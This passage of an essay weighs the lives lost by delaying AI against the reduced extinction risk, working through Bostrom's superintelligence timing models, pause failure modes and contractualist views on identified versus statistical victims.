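The main criticism of Peltzman is that he blamed the law for a decline that also had other causes. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed such a law. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. Peltzman also judged the value of drugs by their sales, although patients and doctors often can't tell whether a drug works. When the FDA later reviewed more than 3,400 products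 from before 1962, it found about three in ten ineffective.

Thalidomide complicates the argument for both sides. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market under the old law by asking for more safety data, so the disaster is not evidence for the 1962 amendments in particular. But the delay protected thousands of American babies because people used the time to find out whether the drug was dangerous. It lasted little more than a year, from September 1960, when Kelsey received the application, to November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug. Peltzman's method is poorly suited to valuing such protection, since a few years of sales figures may not include a rare disaster.

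Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost by not approving the rice. The paper treats approval as a decision that is hard to reverse, which a government may sensibly postpone while it learns more. It calculates that waiting about a decade was justified only if the government believed approval would bring costs of at least $199 million a year.

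The estimated loss to health is about 1.4 million life years. The number of deaths would be much smaller, because one child's death can account for decades of lost life and the measure includes years of blindness and illness. If every lost year came from the death of a child who would otherwise have lived another 60 years, the total would be about 23,000 deaths.

Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that the rice had been available since the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover dispute this in *Disembedding grain* (2016), arguing that breeders had still not produced a version that yielded as well as the rice farmers already grew, and that activists were not the main cause of the delay. The first version also contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. If Stone and Glover are right, quick approval would have brought Indian children little or no benefit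 for much of the decade.

This difficulty is worse for estimates about AI. Peltzman knew how many drugs companies had been producing before the law changed, but nobody has data on how many lives a superintelligence would save.

### Bostrom's simplest model

Bostrom begins with the 170,000 people who die every day. He asks what would be best for people who are alive now, counting only how long and how well they live. He leaves future generations for another paper.

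In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at around 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

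If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be about 33%. Bostrom also allows for life being better afterwards. If it were twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67% under his formula.

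The exact size of the gain matters much less than whether AI can stop ageing at all. Halving the 1,400 years to 700 lowers the limit only to 94%. In November 2026 Bostrom told a podcast that his estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 years was perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that he offers no clinical evidence that such lives are possible. The paper derives the figure by assuming that ageing would stop being dangerous.

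### How long to wait

Most people who want to slow AI don't want to give it up forever, so the more useful part of Bostrom's paper is about timing. He supposes that safety research lowers the risk of disaster by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting a year would then make the launch safer for everyone still alive, but the people who died that year would lose their chance of a very long life.

His appendix gives the best moment to launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

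(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at about 0.07%. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *r* is about 10.5%, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. The best delay would then be about eight months if launching today carried a 20% risk, and about nine years if it carried a 50% risk.

An early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast, and the longest waits are justified when it is slow but still useful. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, someone facing a 20% risk should launch at once, because waiting achieves almost nothing while people keep dying. At 90% a year, waiting a little over a year is enough.

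Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time, first discounting the future so that each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before. A life of many centuries is then worth much less, and the best delay in the 20% example grows from eight months to about two and a half years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero, because every year of waiting postpones a much better life.

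Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, even though the average number of years is the same as not playing. His middle setting, which comes from studies of how people value length of life, treats a life 35 times as long as worth only about 14 times as much. This makes longer waits attractive, but it lowers the limit in the simplest model only from 97% to about 93%.

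### Pausing once AGI exists

In the model so far, safety research is equally productive at every date. Bostrom thinks it would become much more productive once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing about it, and use it to help with the research. Progress would slow again after they had solved the easier problems.

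He divides the time after AGI into four stages. The first lasts weeks or months, the second about a year and the third several years, while the fourth has no end. In some of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year in the first stage, 25% in the second, 5% in the third and 2% in the fourth.

An example shows why this often leads to a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI arrives and the first stage lasts four months. By the end of the second stage, sixteen months after AGI, the risk has halved to about 10%. From then on, research reduces it by only 5% a year. At that rate, under Bostrom's formula, waiting is better than launching only if the risk is above 32%, so the pause should end.

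Bostrom finds that it can be best to reach AGI sooner than planned and then pause. As many people die during a month of waiting before AGI as during a month of waiting after it, but the month after it does more to make the launch safe.

In the last version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its risk could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first. Researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. These tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they are useless if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

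### The death rate in the model

Bostrom uses two death rates that don't match. One is 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. The other, in the timing model, is 2.5% a year, which would be about 205 million deaths in the first year.

He chose 2.5% because a constant yearly risk of one in 40 leaves people with 40 more years on average. But most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so far fewer will die next year than a constant risk implies. As a result, the timing models overstate the deaths from a short delay more than threefold. The simplest model isn't affected, since it uses only the average number of years left.

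Correcting this makes a large difference in some cases. The launch rule still works if the death rate changes over time, provided that one uses the rate at the moment of launch. With 0.75% in place of 2.5%, and safety research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the launch point falls from a 19% risk to about 6%. Starting from 20%, the best delay is then about eleven years instead of eight months. (It would be a little shorter in practice, because the death rate rises as today's population ages.)

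Correcting the death rate has less effect on the case for a short pause after AGI. In the worked example, the risk had fallen to 10% after sixteen months. At the corrected rate, waiting longer is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 12%, so launching is still best. But if the risk had started at 50%, it would have fallen only to 25%. At Bostrom's death rate, launching then would still be best, but at the corrected rate it would be better to wait several more years. These comparisons leave out discounting and risk aversion, but they show that his preference for short delays depends partly on a death rate more than three times too high.

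### A break-even calculation

A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. It compares the number of people who would die because AI's benefits came late with the expected number that a lower risk of extinction would save. All the figures below are calculated from 62 million deaths a year and a population of 8.3 billion, and the 5% is an illustration, not an estimate.

| Delay | Lives lost if AI would avert every death | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even | Lives lost if AI would avert 5% of deaths | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
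|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.75 points | 3.1 million | 0.04 points |
| 2 years | 124 million | 1.5 points | 6.2 million | 0.07 points |
| 14 years | 868 million | 10.5 points | 43 million | 0.5 points |

The one- and two-year rows match the extra time Amodei hopes for. The 14-year row runs from 2026 to 2040, the date the AI Futures Project proposes for superintelligence. This row overstates the number of lives lost under that plan, since superintelligence would not otherwise have arrived in 2026. If it would otherwise have arrived in 2030, the plan would delay it by ten years.

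No technology could avert every death from its first day, partly because new treatments have to be tested, manufactured and delivered to patients. The left half of the table is therefore an upper limit. Averting even 5% of deaths would be an enormous achievement, and delaying it by a year would result in more than 3 million additional deaths.

The table gives percentage points, so the share of the risk that a delay must remove depends on the starting risk. If the chance of extinction is 20%, a one-year delay breaks even in the most demanding case by removing less than a twentieth of it. If the chance is 0.5%, even removing the risk completely would not be enough in that case. With 5% of deaths averted, the delay would need to remove only about a twelfth of that 0.5% risk.

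Two refinements make the required cut smaller. First, people get the cures only if the launch goes well, so if the risk of disaster is 20%, the expected loss from a year's delay is 80% of the lives in the table. Second, counting years of life instead of lives reduces the cut further, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill everyone. If ordinary cures gave each person they saved another ten years and extinction took an average of 40 years from everyone, the required cut would fall by three-quarters. But the second refinement makes no difference if superintelligence would give everyone 1,400 years, since an 80-year-old would then lose as much by dying before the launch as a child would.

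### Criticisms and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, strongly criticises Bostrom's paper and objects that Bostrom doesn't address consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be a bit too strict, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk.

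He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that the average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030. People care about what happens after they die, and many care about generations who don't exist yet. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but only for those alive now, so he leaves out the wish for humanity to continue. He thinks that concern for the living roughly cancels out, because grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young would want AI sooner for their grandparents' sake.

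The journalist Steven Levy pointed out to Bostrom that extinction, unlike ordinary death, also means that nobody else is ever born. Bostrom replied that he had "obviously been very concerned with that" but was asking a narrower question, which was what would be best for people now alive. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* reprints the exchange. He has also said that he wouldn't defend this perspective as the correct one overall, only as one part of a more complicated view. As for consent, he thinks one can work out what would benefit people without claiming the right to decide for them.

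Häggström expected this defence and calls it a motte-and-bailey, making a bold claim and then retreating to a modest one when challenged. He has a point, because Bostrom states that his analysis implies no particular policy but also writes, without that qualification, that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes "reasonably soon". A minister who read only the introduction could easily miss how much the paper leaves out. The criticism doesn't show that the calculation is wrong for the people it covers.

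The calculation has gaps even for them. It treats death as the worst outcome, although a badly designed superintelligence, or a few people who controlled one, could make life worse than death. It also does not estimate how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does calculate that if people could foresee age-related decline slowing by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. Anyone who thinks such treatments are likely should therefore be more patient than his main results suggest.

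### How a pause can backfire

The break-even calculation assumes that a delay makes AI safer. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm instead. In several of them, the extra time would not be used to improve safety. Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or continue in secret. A pause with an exemption for national security could push AI into military programmes, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Companies might also put their effort into paperwork that satisfies a regulator but doesn't make AI safer.

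A pause might also leave the world more dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies trained no new models, AI could leap ahead when the pause ended, which Bostrom thinks could be riskier than steady progress. During the pause, people would still be exposed to existing AI and to other threats that better AI might have reduced. A recession could make countries more hostile to one another, and governments might accuse each other of cheating on an agreement.

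Some of the dangers are political. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Ignored warnings can have the same effect if no disaster follows. A bitter campaign could radicalise some of its supporters and lead companies to unite against their own safety researchers.

A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people who decide are always healthy and not very old, they may keep preferring to wait a little longer while other people die. Enforcing a permanent ban might also require control over people that lasts long after the original danger has passed.

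The likelihood of these outcomes depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company pausing to use some of its lead for safety work, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are now only months apart, so there is little lead to use. A government moratorium could last longer, but brings more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. A worldwide ban would leave fewer places where the work could continue, so it is the most likely to become permanent. He also describes a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their data centres are idle.

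Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, and he admits that a failed call for a pause could still do good, for instance by attracting money to safety research. His list is more a reason to design a pause carefully than to reject all pauses. Some of the failures would also mean fewer lives lost to the delay. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, the world gains little safety, but cures arrive at about the same time as they would have without the pause.

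### The numbers that decide the answer

The example of a pause after AGI can show how a short delay compares with a long one. It again assumes, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the risk of extinction starts at 20% and halves in sixteen months, and that research then lowers it by 5% a year.

| | 16 months | 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 10% | 5% |
| Lives saved on average by the lower risk | 830 million | 1,220 million |
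| Lives lost if AI would avert every death | 83 million | 870 million |
| Lives lost if AI would avert 5% of deaths | 4 million | 43 million |

Both delays save lives on balance under either assumption about AI's benefits. If AI would avert every death, the short delay is much better, saving about 750 million lives on balance, against 350 million for the long one. If AI would avert 5% of deaths, the long delay is better, saving nearly 1.2 billion, against about 830 million for the short one. So a long delay can save lives on balance and still be a mistake, because most of its benefit comes in the first year or two.

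If the risk starts at 1% instead of 20%, the gains shrink to a twentieth, and the short delay saves about 41 million lives on average. That is half the number lost to the delay if AI would avert every death, but ten times the number lost if AI would avert 5% of deaths.

The starting risk and the share of deaths that AI would avert are both disputed, but people can look for evidence about them in safety tests and medical trials. It is harder to establish how much a year of research improves safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this problem by separating the danger of having a powerful AI model in use from the danger of creating a stronger one. In Gan's model, developing the same AI models more slowly adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so a delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the extra time for safety research.

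In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed ends in an irreversible loss of human control 75% of the time. A laboratory could instead put all its computing power into safety research first and then repeat the same development with more powerful computers, reaching each stage no more than a year later. That lowers the risk to 8%. If even one in fifty such losses of control killed everyone, the chance of extinction would fall by about 1.3 percentage points, more than the 0.75 needed to justify a one-year delay in the most demanding case.

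Gan took the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can both keep the monthly risk under the proposed limit of about 1% and finish within a year of the original date. A government would then have to accept either more danger or a longer delay, and a longer delay would mean more deaths from waiting.

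## Do people who cannot yet be identified have a claim to be saved?

On most moral theories, people who cannot yet be identified have a claim to be saved, though on some theories the claim is very weak. Most of the people who would die because AI's cures came late are healthy today, and some haven't been born. Nobody can name most of the people whom a dangerous AI system might kill, either. So if being unidentified weakens a person's claim, it could weaken the case for speed, the case for caution, or both.

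### Identified and statistical lives

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the American economist Thomas Schelling compared two appeals for money. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, people will flood the post office with coins. If Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing a "barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths", few people will reach for their chequebooks. The girl is an identified life, while the patients who would die in the hospitals are statistical lives, real people whom nobody can identify in advance.

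A person can be identified without being named. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), the philosopher Norman Daniels requires very little to identify someone, so a stranger lying injured in a wrecked car on a particular corner counts as an identified victim.

Schelling proposed that economists think about risks instead of individual lives. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Governments now routinely use such values to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. Banzhaf (2014) argues in *Retrospectives* that Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problem of valuing life, but his approach made it worse.

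Delaying AI is more like the hospital tax than the girl's operation. It might cause many deaths, but they would be scattered across countries and decades, and no doctor could identify a particular patient who had died because of the delay.

### Do people give more to a face?

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested Schelling's observation on 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania. Each person earned $5 for completing an unrelated survey and could then give some of it to the charity Save the Children. People who saw a picture of one little girl and read about her gave $2.83 on average, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17.

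Half the participants had first read a short lesson about this tendency. In that half, the girl received $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by leading them to give less to the girl.

Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the result. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a 2024 attempt by Maier and colleagues as failed. They found that identifiability explained essentially none of the variation in giving, and at most about 0.3%. An earlier meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) pooled 41 results and found a real but very small effect. Schelling may therefore have exaggerated how much people prefer identifiable victims.

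How much people give doesn't show how much they owe. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so their result shows only that people were inconsistent, not whether they gave the girl too much or the others too little. A moral argument for putting identified people first would need a better basis than people's stronger feelings for them.

In 2009, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler considered whether limited money should go to treating people who already had AIDS or to preventing new infections, which could save more lives. They argued that because all lives have equal worth, there is no sound moral reason to prefer the patients whom doctors can already identify. The philosopher Johann Frick disputes this in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*. He agrees that the lives are equally valuable, but thinks the people concerned may have unequal claims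 to be saved.

### Three vaccines for a million children

Frick's argument belongs to contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed. Contractualists hold that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. They compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add them up, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

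Weighing each person's complaint against an action is harder when nobody knows who will be harmed. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Frick defends an ex ante answer, which judges an action by each person's chances before the outcome is known. On this view, the strength of a person's complaint is the size of her possible loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand risk of death therefore gives her a complaint one-thousandth as strong as certain death would.

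Frick illustrates this with a virus that will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines:

1. The first saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
2. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection at all. One child's luck doesn't affect another's.
3. The third fully protects 999,000 children but is useless for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already name because they share a genetic trait.

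*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) scores a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Each child can then expect 8 with the first vaccine and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 with the second. Every parent who cared only about her own child would choose the second, and Frick concludes that the government should too. Whatever happens, the government can tell each family that it did what was best for their child given what anyone knew at the time.

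The government can't say that to the 1,000 named children if it chooses the third vaccine. They are certain to die, so their complaint is far stronger than one about a paralysed leg. Frick therefore ranks the second vaccine above the first and the first above the third, even though the second and third would each result in about 1,000 deaths.

On an ex post view, people's complaints depend on what will actually happen to someone. If a million children get the second vaccine, at least one will almost certainly die. That child, whoever it is, has a full complaint about dying, which outweighs anyone's complaint about a paralysed leg. A strict ex post contractualist would therefore choose the first vaccine and leave a million children with a paralysed leg, which most parents would find very hard to accept.

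These views would treat patients waiting for AI's cures quite differently. On the ex ante view, a healthy person with a tiny chance of needing a future drug has only a tiny complaint about a delay, however many others are in the same position. On the ex post view, the complaint of whoever will die without the drug counts now.

### The miner and the glass boxes

Frick accepts that his view favours some identified people even when more people would die as a result. In another of his cases, a miner called Jones is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead pay for safety improvements that cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner's complaint about an extra two-percentage-point risk of death comes close to Jones's complaint about certain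 death.

But if there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick's theory would still favour saving Jones. Frick thinks that goes too far, and says that at some point contractualists have to add a principle that takes account of how many people die.

Rüger makes a more basic objection, using a hypothetical case. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent scars that reduce each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her.

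Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so each can expect about 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then implies that you should let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why painting the glass should matter, since the same things happen to the people inside.

This is a good objection to discounting a complaint merely because we don't know whose it is, but it gives weaker support to the ex post view itself. Rüger admits that ex post contractualists would also need another principle to avoid paralysing a million legs, so both sides have to consider overall consequences.

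Daniels thinks reasonable people can disagree about identified and statistical victims. *Two Dreams* (2012), an editorial in the same issue of the *Hastings Center Report*, describes the problem this leaves for governments, which have to make policy even when neither side's arguments are decisive. In his wider work on health care, Daniels recommends a fair procedure for such cases. Officials should publish their reasons, rely on reasons that those affected can recognise as relevant, and let people challenge the decision. A government planning a halt on AI training could follow this advice by publishing an estimate of how many future patients the halt would harm and explaining how much weight it gave those patients.

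### Patients now, and patients later

Suppose a government delays frontier AI by two years. Nobody knows which diseases the delayed models would help to cure, or when, so any figures have to be invented. Assume that AI will lead to a cure for each of three diseases, that testing will keep each cure from reaching patients before 2034, and that each cure is equally likely to arrive in any of the 20 years from 2034 to 2053. The delay makes each cure arrive two years later than it otherwise would.

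| Person | Risk of dying from the disease without the delay | Risk with the delay | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman with motor neurone disease who has until 2029 | 100% | 100% | None |
| A woman with the Huntington's gene who has until 2050 | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| A healthy man with a 2% chance of otherwise dying of a cancer in the 2040s | 0.85% | 1.05% | 0.2 points |

The woman with motor neurone disease is the most likely to appear in a campaign against the delay, because she is visibly dying now. But on these assumptions the delay doesn't make her worse off, since no cure could have reached her in time. She would have a complaint if the delay kept her out of a trial she could have joined before 2029, or if the government took away something that already helped her. Being identified isn't enough by itself to give her a claim, just as it wasn't enough for the dying American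 patients who sued for experimental drugs.

The woman with the Huntington's gene has a much better complaint because she is certain to need a cure and has time to benefit from one. She feels well now, but the disease will eventually kill her unless someone finds a cure, and the delay adds ten percentage points to her risk of dying from it.

Judged by their risks beforehand, the healthy man's complaint is only a fiftieth as strong as hers. But if a million people share his risk, the delay will kill 2,000 of them on average. People die of this cancer every year, so some will die during the two-year delay, whenever the cure would have come. Suppose the cure arrives in 2042 and historians agree that it would otherwise have come in 2040. It will then be possible to identify the people who died of the cancer in between, although nobody could have identified them in 2026.

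The assumption that AI will definitely produce a cure is generous. If there were only a one-in-five chance that a cure depended on the delayed models, the added risks would fall to 2 percentage points for the woman with the Huntington's gene and 0.04 percentage points for the healthy man. This discount also applies on most ex post views, because it is no longer certain that the delay will harm anyone.

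There are also people who are ill or certain to become ill but don't know it. A man whose mother had Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. If he hasn't been tested, the delay seems to add 5 percentage points to his risk, half of what it adds for the woman who knows she has it. But if he carries the gene, he has as much to lose as she does. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021), Bastian Steuwer argues that we should discount complaints by the objective risk people face, not by our ignorance of it. That seems right here, because if the man has the gene, being untested doesn't make his complaint any weaker.

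### People not yet born

If slowing AI delays a cure from 2043 to 2045, a child born in 2036 might die of the disease in 2044. She might never have existed without the delay, so it may not have harmed her, even though it seems obvious that it did.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A policy that affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children therefore changes who is born. If the girl's parents met because the halt made her father lose a job in another city, she would not exist without the halt. As long as her short life was worth living, the halt did not make her worse off.

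Parfit didn't think this excused policymakers. He imagined a government that can afford only one of two medical programmes. It could test pregnant women for a condition that would disable their child, and cure those who have it. Or it could test women who plan to conceive, and warn those with a different, temporary condition to wait two months. Either programme would lead to 1,000 healthy children being born each year instead of 1,000 disabled ones. Cancelling the pregnancy programme would harm particular children, while cancelling the other would harm no particular child, since the healthy children would have been different people. Parfit still thought the programmes were equally worthwhile.

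If he was right, a government has as much reason to consider a disease that will strike children in 2044 as if it knew exactly who they would be. But that reason isn't quite a *claim*, because the girl can't say "you made my chances worse", as a patient alive today can. This matters to an argument about rights, because a right belongs to somebody. In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2014), Caspar Hare discusses a similar contrast between duties we owe to a particular person, such as not feeding you contaminated food, and duties we may not owe to anybody.

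Contractualists can partly avoid the problem by thinking about positions that people will occupy, such as "a child who gets leukaemia in 2044", instead of particular people. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that it matters whether we know that anyone will occupy the position. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The chance of killing somebody is the same, but Zameska says that you should destroy the box, because you certainly owe the person in front of the gun a justification, but the box may be empty.

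Unless there is a catastrophe first, some children will certainly have leukaemia in 2044, even though nobody knows who they will be, so they are not much like the box. People in the year 3000 are a better match, since whether there are any may depend on what happens with AI. On Zameska's view, then, a claim is weaker if the claimant may never exist, but not merely because nobody knows who the claimant will be.

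### Victims of an AI catastrophe

People who might die in an AI disaster usually cannot be identified in advance either. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody will use an AI system to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. With 8.3 billion people alive, each person's risk of dying in it is about 1 in 83,000. On Frick's view, each of them has only a very small complaint, like the healthy man's complaint about the delayed cancer drug. Anyone who dismisses the pandemic's victims because they are anonymous must also dismiss most of the patients AI might help in future.

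Extinction is different because everyone alive at the time would die, so a government could already list nearly all the victims of an extinction in 2030. But being able to name the victims doesn't make extinction more likely. If a delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each living person's ex ante complaint against going ahead without the delay would be a one-point risk of death, and being identifiable would make that complaint neither stronger nor weaker.

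Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, shows how weak such complaints can be. A philanthropist can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives on average. But each person's chance of escaping death would rise by only one in two million, a tiny gain compared with that of each patient. Someone who refuses to add small complaints together must therefore choose the treatment.

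This does not support the claims of AI's future patients. The ten patients have the stronger claim because a treatment exists and will almost certainly save them, and their being identified adds nothing to that claim. Rejecting a two-year delay would not offer the woman with the Huntington's gene anything so definite. It would spare the healthy man an added risk of 1 in 500, which is far more than each of Curran's 100 million would gain, but still very little compared with an almost certain rescue.

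Switching to an ex post view helps some of these people more than others. Deaths from cancer are mostly independent of one another, so a small risk to each of millions of people makes it nearly certain that someone will die. A 1% risk of extinction, however, is a 1% chance that everyone dies of it and a 99% chance that nobody does, so the chance that *someone* dies is no higher than the chance that any particular person does. Curran discounts ex post complaints by the chance that somebody will suffer the harm. On that approach, the ex post view greatly strengthens the healthy man's complaint but doesn't strengthen the complaints of people worried about extinction.

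Some ex post contractualists count a possible death in full however unlikely it is, and Zameska works with a version of this view. It would give possible deaths from extinction the same weight as deaths from late cures, but it would also give a one-in-a-billion risk of death the same weight as a near-certainty, which is hard to believe.

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived afterwards from being born. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Frick have separately argued that this is not part of what would make causing extinction wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Beard and Kaczmarek dispute their assumptions about merely possible people. Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, people who never exist are in a stranger position than the girl who dies in 2044, because no one will ever exist to make their complaint.

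Being unidentified does not in itself weaken a person's claim to benefit from AI or to be protected from its risks. A low probability of that benefit or harm can weaken the claim, as can doubt about whether the person will ever exist. A minister deciding on a two-year delay shouldn't disregard future cancer patients because she has never met them, or treat a dying patient's photograph as evidence that the delay would cause that patient's death.

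## Do claims to AI's benefits weigh as much as claims to be safe from it?

A claim to AI's benefits can weigh as much as a claim to safety when the benefit would save someone's life and the danger is small. Safety claims become stronger as the danger grows. They are strongest when the people in danger never agreed to it and would gain little, or when the benefit is only money.

### The case for equal weight

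Suppose delaying AI by two years would raise Ana's risk of dying from her illness by one percentage point, because her cure might come too late. Going ahead without the delay would raise her brother Luis's risk of dying in an AI disaster by the same amount. Since the added risk of death is the same for both, Ana can fairly ask a minister who thinks Luis's claim is stronger to explain why.

Ana's cure and the disaster are both forecasts, since nobody has seen a superintelligence cure a disease or kill anyone. If the minister discounts the cure for lack of evidence, she has to discount the disaster by the same standard.

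She also can't say that waiting is the safe choice, because every option leaves somebody in danger. Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, since a person can stay healthy by refusing to play. Without superintelligence, people will go on dying of disease and old age, and will remain exposed to wars and engineered diseases that a well-designed superintelligence might help prevent.

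This argument shows that a minister can't dismiss Ana's claim merely because it is to a benefit. But it rests only on what Ana and Luis could lose and how likely each loss is. Luis's claim might still be stronger because of how he would die, or because nobody asked him whether he accepted the risk.

### Gas in the next room

Most people think that causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a hospital where doctors could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who couldn't be moved. The doctors would neither want his death nor gain anything from it. Foot still thought that making the gas would be very different from an ordinary choice about whom to save, and that the sixth patient's relatives would presumably win if they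 sued.

She contrasted this with a hospital that is short of a drug. One patient needs the whole supply, while five others need a fifth each. If the doctors treat the five, one patient dies and five live, as with the gas. But here the doctors are choosing between people who need aid, whereas with the gas they would injure one person to aid others.

If Ana is one of the five patients and Luis is in the next room, Luis's claim is stronger than Ana's. For a company, launching a dangerous AI system is like making the gas, and waiting is like failing to save the five.

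Foot did not think this settled every case. She said she wasn't arguing that we may never injure one person to aid others, "whatever the balance of good and evil", and she called what we would do if a great many people were involved "another matter". Many people who reject using the gas to save five patients would accept it to save five million, though nobody can say at exactly what number they would change their minds.

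The distinction also matters less when a government is deciding. Foot held that we have a stricter duty not to injure people than to stop others from injuring them. A government that lets a company launch is failing to stop someone else from causing any harm that results, and one that imposes a halt is at most blocking a rescue. The difference between those two wrongs is much smaller than the difference between killing and not helping. But Foot did call the duty to prevent injury very strict, and protecting citizens is a large part of a government's job.

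In a short reply to Foot's article, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a doctor could give the whole supply of the scarce drug to the one patient without wronging the other five. Her reason was that he didn't owe it to any of them and hadn't wasted it. But if he left it unused, she thought all six could complain.

On Anscombe's view, Ana's complaint about a delay depends partly on what people do with the time. If engineers and computers stand idle for two years, that is like leaving the drug in the cupboard. If a laboratory uses the two years to make its system less likely to kill people, it has used its resources to help somebody, even if not Ana. Most people would disagree with Anscombe that the doctor may ignore how many people the drug could save, but her point about waste doesn't depend on that.

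### Changing the odds

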